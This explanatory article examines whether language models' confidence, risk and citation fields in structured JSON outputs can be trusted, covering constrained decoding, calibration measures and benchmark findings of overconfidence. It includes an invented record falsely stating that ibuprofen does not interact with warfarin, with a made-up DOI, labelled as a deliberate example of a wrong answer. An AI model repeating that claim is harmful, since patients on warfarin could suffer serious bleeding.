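# Confidence, risk and citation fields in structured outputs: how far a language model's reports on its own answers can be trusted

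## What does a model do when it fills in a confidence, risk or citation field?

A structured output is a reply from a language model in a fixed, machine-readable form, so that another program can use it without a person reading it first. Businesses use structured outputs to copy figures out of invoices, sort customer messages and fill in medical records. Developers often add fields for the model's confidence, the risk involved or the answer's source, and then build rules on those fields. For example, a program might accept an answer if the confidence is above 0.9, or send the case to a person if the risk is "high". Whether such rules make sense depends on how the model produces those values.

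### From tokens to a record

A language model is a program that computes how a text is likely to go on. It reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare one, a few digits, a bracket. The text that it starts from is the prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents that go with them. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that, and so on until the reply ends. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of a reply, and the vertical bar means "given", the probability of the whole reply is a product:

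p(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The factors on the right are token probabilities. (Programmers mostly work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities, because sums are easier to handle than long products.) A token probability measures how likely a piece of wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely a claim is to be true. For example, "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "That is fine" can all express the same answer, so they split its probability between them.

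JSON is the usual notation for records that programs exchange. It writes a record as field names and their values inside curly brackets. A schema specifies which fields a record has, what type of value each holds (such as text or a number), and which values are allowed.

A developer can ask for the record by describing its fields in the prompt. The model usually produces them, but some software breaks if a single bracket is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% on the company's own test of complicated schemas, while a new version of GPT-4o, trained specifically for this task, scored 93%.

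OpenAI closed the remaining gap with constrained decoding, which means blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed. After each token it works out which tokens the grammar allows next. At the start of a record an opening curly bracket is fine; once the text reads `{"val`, another opening bracket is not. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as a formula, which in words comes to this:

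p(next token, constrained) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × [1 if the token is valid, 0 if not]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1 again. With this constraint, GPT-4o scored 100% on the test, compared with 93% from training alone.

This rescaling can hide the model's most likely answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a risk field allows only "low", "medium" and "high", but without this constraint the model would give "unknown" a probability of 0.50, "low" 0.30, and "medium" and "high" 0.10 each. The constraint removes "unknown" and raises "low" to 0.60 and the other two to 0.20 each. The record will most likely read "low", and it won't show that "unknown" was more likely before the constraint was applied.

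Real cases are usually less extreme, because developers normally combine the two methods, so the model has already read the permitted values in its prompt. Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt, according to *Structured outputs* in its documentation for the Claude models. Lee and colleagues did not test the constraint without such a description, because the constraint alone produced incoherent text. But even a model that has read the list of permitted values cannot write "unknown" if the list does not contain it.

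### A record that passes every check

The record below and the article it cites are invented. The question was whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a headache.

```json
{
  "answer": "Yes. Ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin.",
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "risk": "low",
  "citation": {
    "title": "Short-term ibuprofen use in patients on warfarin",
    "year": 2019,
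    "doi": "10.5555/invented.2019.0417"
  }
}
```

The answer is dangerously wrong, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The record would still pass a schema that requires every field to be present, the confidence to be between 0 and 1, the risk to be one of three words, the year to be a whole number, and the DOI to start with "10." and have a slash in the right place. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is the permanent code under which a publisher registers an article.

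The large providers promise roughly this much and no more. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's current guide, promises that a reply will not omit a required field or contain a value from outside a closed list. Anthropic guarantees the required fields and their types. Google's *Structured outputs* promises replies that adhere to the schema, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* adds limits for numbers and a fixed order of fields. The details differ in ways that matter for a confidence field:

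| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields and types | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed list of values | Yes | Yes, but capital letters may differ | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Not in the API; some helper libraries check afterwards | Yes |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones | As in the schema, from Gemini 2.5 on |

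Under Anthropic's API, a confidence of 95 or 1.2 is as valid as 0.95 unless the developer's code checks the range. An example schema in Anthropic's documentation, for sorting customer feedback, specifies only that its "confidence" field is a number, so the model has to infer the scale from the name. Output can also fail to match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons, or if the reply hits the length limit and breaks off in the middle of the record.

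None of these promises covers whether the content is true. OpenAI warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and the 2024 announcement gave the example of a wrong step in a calculation inside a valid record.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested whether records that fit a schema also contain correct values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned valid records 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records had no wrong values. The highest share of exactly right values for any model was 83.0% on written passages, 67.2% on transcribed document pages and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. In one case, the source text supported "country music artist" but the reply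 read "American country music artist", an error no validator will catch.

These percentages are somewhat harsh. Singh and colleagues marked "United States" wrong where the reference had "American", marked correct items wrong if they were out of order, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Newer models may well do better. But the task was easy in one important respect, because the right values were in the text the model was given. For a confidence or risk rating, there is usually no text to copy from.

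### What the values would have to mean

A confidence of 0.95 means that, among many answers given that number, about 95 in 100 should be right. Researchers call such a number verbalized confidence; a plainer term is "stated confidence". Constrained decoding ensures that the field contains a number, but no step copies the answer's token probability into it. The model generates "0.95" because those characters are a likely continuation of the question, the answer and the word "confidence". The token probability of the answer itself might have been 0.6. Training may still have made the stated number informative, but only comparing it with outcomes across many answers can show whether it did.

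In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured Output Confidence Score*, a developer described asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 on each item the model extracted, with the description "Your confidence (0-100) that this load data is correct". The developer reported that the scores were far too high and that the model sometimes returned 100 when the input was gibberish. This is one user's report, with no model named and no count of how often it happened, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. It is also unclear what "correct" should mean for data extracted from gibberish. But the report is consistent with a warning in OpenAI's guide that the model always tries to follow the schema and may make up values if the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI also requires developers to mark every field as required, so a developer who wants the model to be able to leave a value out has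 to allow an explicit "null" or tell the model in the prompt to return something empty.

The risk field uses one word for both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. "Low" could mean that bleeding is unlikely or that it would be minor, and a schema that only lists three permitted words does not specify which. It is also unclear what the risk refers to. In the warfarin record, it might be the risk of taking the two drugs together or the risk of acting on this particular answer, which depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Developers also use risk fields for actions. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the model can rate the risk of its own commands.

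An article with the cited title, year and DOI may not exist, in which case the citation is fabricated. If the article does exist, it may not say what the answer says, and even if it supports the answer, the model may not have used it to produce the answer. The schema can't detect any of these problems. A pattern for the DOI checks only the code's format, and the model can generate a correctly formatted code, one token at a time, for an article that doesn't exist. For example, the sample reply for extracting data from research papers in OpenAI's guide is a complete, correctly formatted record of an evidently made-up paper, with title, authors, abstract and keywords. The paper is on quantum algorithms in interstellar navigation, by Dr. Stella Voyager, Dr. Nova Star and Dr. Lyra Hunter.

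Citation fields are more reliable when the software fetches documents and places them in the prompt, which is called retrieval, because the model can then copy a real title instead of composing one. Anthropic has a separate feature, Citations, for citing documents that the developer provides. Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer combines it with a JSON schema, because Citations inserts references between stretches of text, which the schema does not permit. So a citation inside a JSON record is ordinary generated text, even if the provider offers a stricter citation feature for prose.

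### Why the order of the fields matters

The model generates the record from left to right, so each field depends on those before it. In the warfarin record, the answer comes first, and the confidence number that follows is conditioned on the question and the words "Yes. Ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin." The risk rating comes after both, and "high" would be an odd continuation of a flat denial at 95% confidence. The citation comes last, so the model generates its title after text that already denies the interaction. A mistake in the answer becomes part of the text from which the model generates the other three fields, so they are closer to restatements of the answer than to separate checks on it.

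If the schema puts the confidence field first, the model assigns a probability of being right to an answer it has not yet written, then writes the answer with that number in its context. Developers should check the order of the fields in the reply, because it can differ from the order in the schema. Anthropic puts required fields first, so an optional confidence field listed before a required answer will come after it in the reply.

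Models that reason at length before they reply complicate this. Anthropic applies the schema only to the final reply and leaves the preceding reasoning ("thinking") unconstrained. The model may already have worked out its answer there, perhaps with doubts that it leaves out of the record. If so, a confidence field at the top of the record looks like a forecast but describes an answer the model has already written.

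## How is a stated confidence tested?

To test a confidence field, a developer needs a set of questions with known answers. The model fills in a record for each question, and a person or a program marks each answer 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. This produces a list that pairs each stated confidence with a mark. Developers mostly have to run this test themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

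Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. If it stated 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, because none of the answers given 0.98 would be right. A program that sends the least confident tenth of its records to a person needs only discrimination, but one that weighs the probability of an error against the harm it would do also needs calibration.

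### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose Model A answers ten questions. Eight of its answers have a stated confidence of 0.95, and six of those are right. The other two have a confidence of 0.60, and one is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

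ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

In the group at 0.95, accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.20. In the group at 0.60, the gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

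Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.9025. The two confident errors make up 1.805 of Model A's total of 2.34. Dividing that total by ten gives 0.234.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet would win, with a tie counting as half a win. Model A has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 2 and equal confidence in 13, so AUROC is (6 + 6.5) ÷ 21, or about 0.60.

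Model B gives the same ten answers but always states 0.70.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.234 | 0.21 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Model B looks better on two of the three measures, but its confidence field doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. GPT-4 gave a similar result when Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested it on a set of grade-school maths problems in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. It stated 100% confidence in every answer, and since 93.6% of the answers were right, its ECE was only 0.064.

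It is less obvious why the Brier score also favours Model B. A formula that Murphy published in 1973, and that weather forecasters use, splits the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.034 for Model A. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from overall accuracy, and is 0.010 for Model A. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model B has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. Model A scores worse because its poor calibration adds more to its score than separating the answers takes off.

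But Model A's fault is easier to repair. If a developer replaces 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.50, the calibration error disappears and the Brier score falls to 0.20, which is better than Model B's. (In practice, this would take far more than ten answers.) Relabelling can't help Model B, because all its answers have the same number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That is reasonable if a program uses a threshold that nobody will adjust. Otherwise I would put more weight on discrimination, because a developer with enough graded answers can correct the level of the numbers but not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

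*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a milder version of the same trade-off in real data. It compares stated confidence with self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, it mostly stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, so it was seldom far off but gave little information about whether a particular answer was right.

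### Honest reporting and the choice of groups

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states p. The Brier penalty it can expect is:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence p is 0.7, the honest number. Stating 0.95 raises it from 0.21 to about 0.27. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so the best policy would be to claim certainty.

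Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as the baseline for its multiple-choice test. It is better than Model A's score, although the guesser is wrong three times out of four.

ECE has a different weakness because its value depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Researchers often use ten groups of equal width, such as 0.80 to 0.90. Suppose a model states 0.82 for five answers, all of them right, and 0.88 for five more, of which three are right. In one group, average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.80, so ECE is 0.05. With twenty groups, the two sets of answers are separated, with gaps of 0.18 and 0.28, and ECE rises to 0.23. The wider group hid these gaps because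 confidence was too low for the first set and too high for the second.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises from each group to the next. The number of groups often matters less than in the invented example. When Ghosh and colleagues went from ten groups to fifteen, the ECE of stated confidence rose only from 0.033 to 0.037.

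### Setting aside the least confident answers

A business may care most about how many errors remain in the other answers if a person checks the least confident ones. The risk-coverage curve shows this. Coverage is the share of answers kept, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. Model A has an error rate of 30% if the program keeps all ten answers, and 25% if it sets aside the two with a confidence of 0.60. With Model B, the program can only set answers aside at random, so the expected error rate stays at 30%. A perfect ranking would have no errors up to a coverage of 70%.

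Model A's curve has only two points that a threshold can reach, because no threshold can split the eight answers at 0.95. Real models have this problem too. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on an entire dataset, and that more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. Some researchers join the reachable points with straight lines, which adds coverages that no threshold can produce. The paper reports that this choice alone can completely reverse the ranking of methods, and recommends drawing the curve in steps.

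### Same answers, different token probabilities

The same measures can compare stated confidence with the token probability of the answer. But software can compute that probability after any text, including text that did not produce the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested how much the choice of text matters.

Kim and Kang asked five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed the text that came before the answer. For each text, they computed the answer's token probability, averaged over its tokens so that long answers were not penalised. The texts included the bare question and the original prompt up to the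 point where the model had written its guess.

| Averages over the 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

When only the question preceded the answer, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Changing only the text before the answer shifted that gap by 0.287 and reversed which signal looked better in 8 of the 20 combinations. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189, and the confidence intervals again supported 8 reversals.

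The average ECE of token probability hardly changes in the table because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Low probabilities are closer to the actual accuracy on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, and high ones are closer on easy questions. Token probability was better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those with accuracy below one half. So a comparison by ECE partly measures how hard the questions are. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and by that measure token probability ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations.

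In one series of prompt edits, telling the model to give only a short guess improved the ranking most. A likely reason is that, after a bare question, much of the probability goes to full-sentence wordings of the same answer. Adding a request for a probability changed AUROC by only 0.002.

The shift also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The number of ECE reversals stayed at 8 whether Kim and Kang used 5 groups or 50. The shift was much weaker when the models picked a lettered option, which is closer to a schema field with a closed list of values. In that format, the signal with the better AUROC never changed. The study did not cover commercial models, long answers or models that reason before they reply.

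It makes sense for developers to read token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, as Kim and Kang recommend. When they fitted a correction to the token probabilities under one prompt and applied it under another, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under that second prompt, in all 20 combinations. Developers therefore need to retest a threshold when they change the prompt.

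Stated confidence has measurement problems. When Kim and Kang inserted answers for the models to rate, average confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs. On trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

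### Why earlier comparisons disagree

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) concluded that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that token probability and agreement between samples both did better than stated confidence. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things.

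Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from most of the models, so they drew ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence to compare with stated confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.024, against 0.078 for the share. But the share ranked the answers slightly better, with an area under the accuracy-coverage curve of 0.950 against 0.937. On the other two datasets, stated confidence did better on both measures.

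Xiong and colleagues also measured agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5, but they prompted the model to reason step by step and state a confidence. Averaged over five datasets, agreement had an AUROC of 0.730, against 0.564 for stated confidence under the same kind of prompt. When they instead asked for several guesses with a probability for each, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement, though its AUROC of 0.652 was still lower. This comparison is rough because the prompts also changed the answers, but it suggests that the two papers' calibration results differ less than their conclusions imply.

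Their separate test of token probability, on GPT-3, shows that ECE depends heavily on how the probability is calculated. The model solved only 11.5% of the maths problems. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gave an ECE of 0.077, adjusting that product for length gave 0.724, and using only the tokens of the final answer gave 0.356. All three methods had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.54 for stated confidence. The unadjusted product had the lowest ECE largely because its values were low and most answers were wrong.

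The same caution applies to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which reports an ECE of 0.783 for Gemma-3-4B's stated confidence and 0.497 for its token probability. Accuracy was 15.7%, so the signal with lower confidence values had an advantage. The term "token probability" also varies in meaning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the probabilities of the digits in the confidence number, not those of the answer.

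Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods. Nine methods took probabilities or samples from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and the other six used a prompt that did. For four of the fifteen, the published description did not fully specify which text came before the answer. Kim and Kang's own experiment varied token probabilities but not samples, so it only partly explains the dispute between Tian and Xiong, who also used different models and tasks and preferred different measures.

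## How closely does stated confidence track accuracy in current models?

According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models can state well-calibrated confidence when prompted in the right way. A year later, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence useful in chat models, while Xiong and colleagues found it mostly too high. Developers have since replaced the models tested in all four papers. In tests of newer models, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranges from a few percentage points to more than 50, depending on the model and the task.

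### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions in four groups of 50. Its first author wrote them by hand and keeps them private so that no model can have been trained on them. The spatial questions are about where things end up after a series of movements, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in the bottom. The mathematical questions are calculations in which a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The third group is about particular words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last group is about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

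The researchers put the questions to each of 15 models three times, asking for a JSON object with an answer from A to D, followed by the probability that the answer was right. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random choice among the four options. The researchers counted refusals and unreadable replies as random answers at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better. Most refusals were on the book questions, where OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

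The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) and is not from the paper.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
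| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
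| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the baseline for random guessing at 25% confidence. A model can score worse than this baseline even when its confidence is informative. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right two times out of three and scored better than it would have by always stating 67% confidence.

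In the last column's comparison, stated confidence was no better than a constant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at the top, but stated confidence improved Opus 4.6's score by 0.079 over a constant and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040, so more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result came from being right more often. Flash-Lite, the worst of the 15, stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was hardly more accurate when its stated confidence was higher.

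Some of the good scores may come from telling the four kinds of question apart. The human tester was right on 88% of the calculations, 92% of the spatial questions, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those accuracies who always gave the figure for that kind of question as their confidence would score 0.157, compared with 0.224 for stating 66% every time. The questions differ less obviously when a program extracts the same five fields from thousands of similar invoices.

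On the unknowable questions, the models mostly gave a confidence of 25%, as the prompt had suggested for a random choice. They were right much more often than that, possibly because the correct option was the most plausible of the four. So the better models were underconfident on these questions, which is the safer error for most uses.

The human result is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The four accuracies above also average 66%, while the paper reports 70.5% for all questions together. The benchmark has only 200 questions, all multiple-choice and in English, and outsiders can't inspect them. It is therefore better for showing that models differ widely than for predicting how any of them will do on other work.

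### Harder questions, larger gaps

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered analysis of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including tests with replies in JSON. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. But all except the smallest model were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

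Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when people show it. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster. Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. The models stated 34.2% on average for a margin of one year, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the real figure was 92.0%.

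Some models' confidence barely changed with the margin. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence falls in step with the best achievable accuracy and 1 means, roughly, that it does not change. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, which would help them on this test, but all 11 models had much the same opportunity to learn them.

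Small models can be severely overconfident on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* covers five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their accuracy was between 16% and 29%, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher, which puts it at roughly 85% to 98%. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the token probability of the same answers. The models were just as clearly overconfident when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier tests, the calibration error of stated confidence was often close to that of token probability or lower, so a developer who tested one of these models on easy cases could conclude that the confidence field works.

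The audit also found that a model may not give a usable confidence number. With one of five prompt wordings, Mistral-7B produced a readable confidence on only 0.2% to 4.6% of the questions in three of the five datasets. Averaging over all wordings hides this failure, because the model then appears to give a readable confidence 60% to 70% of the time. A schema that requires a number would fix this problem but would not reduce the overconfidence.

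Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, gave 48 models from 2024 and earlier the 300 questions of a self-assessment exam for specialists. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%, while average confidence stayed between 8.0 and 9.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The models analysed by question difficulty showed the hard-easy effect: as questions became harder for human candidates, accuracy dropped but confidence stayed level. The highest AUROC for any model was 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-o1 preview, the most accurate and best calibrated model, had an AUROC of 0.576.

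Nearly half of those questions (138) came with an image, but the models received only the text. A doctor who could not see the endoscopy picture would presumably be less sure. However, the prompt told the models to answer as experts, which Naderi and colleagues suspect raised their stated confidence. The models are also now old, so the study is more useful as a general warning about medical confidence fields than as a guide to any model on sale.

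Newer models have been tested on a much harder exam, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. Its leaderboard lists both accuracy and calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each group of answers before averaging and then takes the root, so large gaps count for more. In the May 2026 figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 46.4% of the questions with a calibration error of 51 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% and 38 points, Meta's Muse Spark 40.6% and 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2% and 47 points. The leaderboard has since added stronger models, and the top one is right on 54.8% but still has an error of 39 points. For Sonnet 5.5, a recent Claude model, Scale Labs gives an accuracy but no calibration error.

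These errors are large partly because of how the exam was built. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple-choice, so the exam collects questions that models are likely to get confidently wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also add to the error, because a right answer given at 95% confidence is then scored as a confident failure. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The gaps between confidence and accuracy would be smaller on an ordinary workload, but the exam is still informative about the rare hard cases in such a workload, which a confidence field is supposed to catch.

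### When the answer is a finished piece of work

Many programs now give a model a whole task, such as fixing a bug or running an analysis, instead of a question. A model that works through such a task in many steps, using tools like a file editor, is called an agent. Its confidence field has to cover all of those steps.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions on average change 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. One version of this agent made its estimate before the work began, with only the task description and the existing code. Another reviewed the finished code change. A third also reviewed the change, but was told to look for bugs before estimating. None of them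 could run the code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

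After an ordinary review, the estimates were 34 to 55 points too high and hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. Estimates were much more often far too high than far too low. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. Using a model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given a better Brier score than any of the three versions.

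The estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviewers' estimates did, even though the reviewers had more information. With so few successes, the differences in AUROC are well within chance. The interval for Claude's 0.55, for example, runs from 0.42 to 0.67. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the first agent gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

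Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points and produced the best calibration for all three. On one task, the ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave an estimate of 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly gave only 25%, because another function would still leave the new field out of the output. The bug search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

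But when estimates are too high across the board, anything that lowers them brings them closer to the truth. The search for bugs did only this for GPT-5.2-Codex, lowering its estimates by 0.11 on solved tasks and 0.12 on failed ones. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell two to four times as far on failed tasks as on solved ones, which would be a real gain, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

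Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell as it worked, from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters. It fell about as much for tasks that later succeeded as for those that failed. A developer who asked at the halfway point would see an ECE of 0.19, much better than the 0.37 after a review, even though the estimates barely separated successes from failures (AUROC 0.52).

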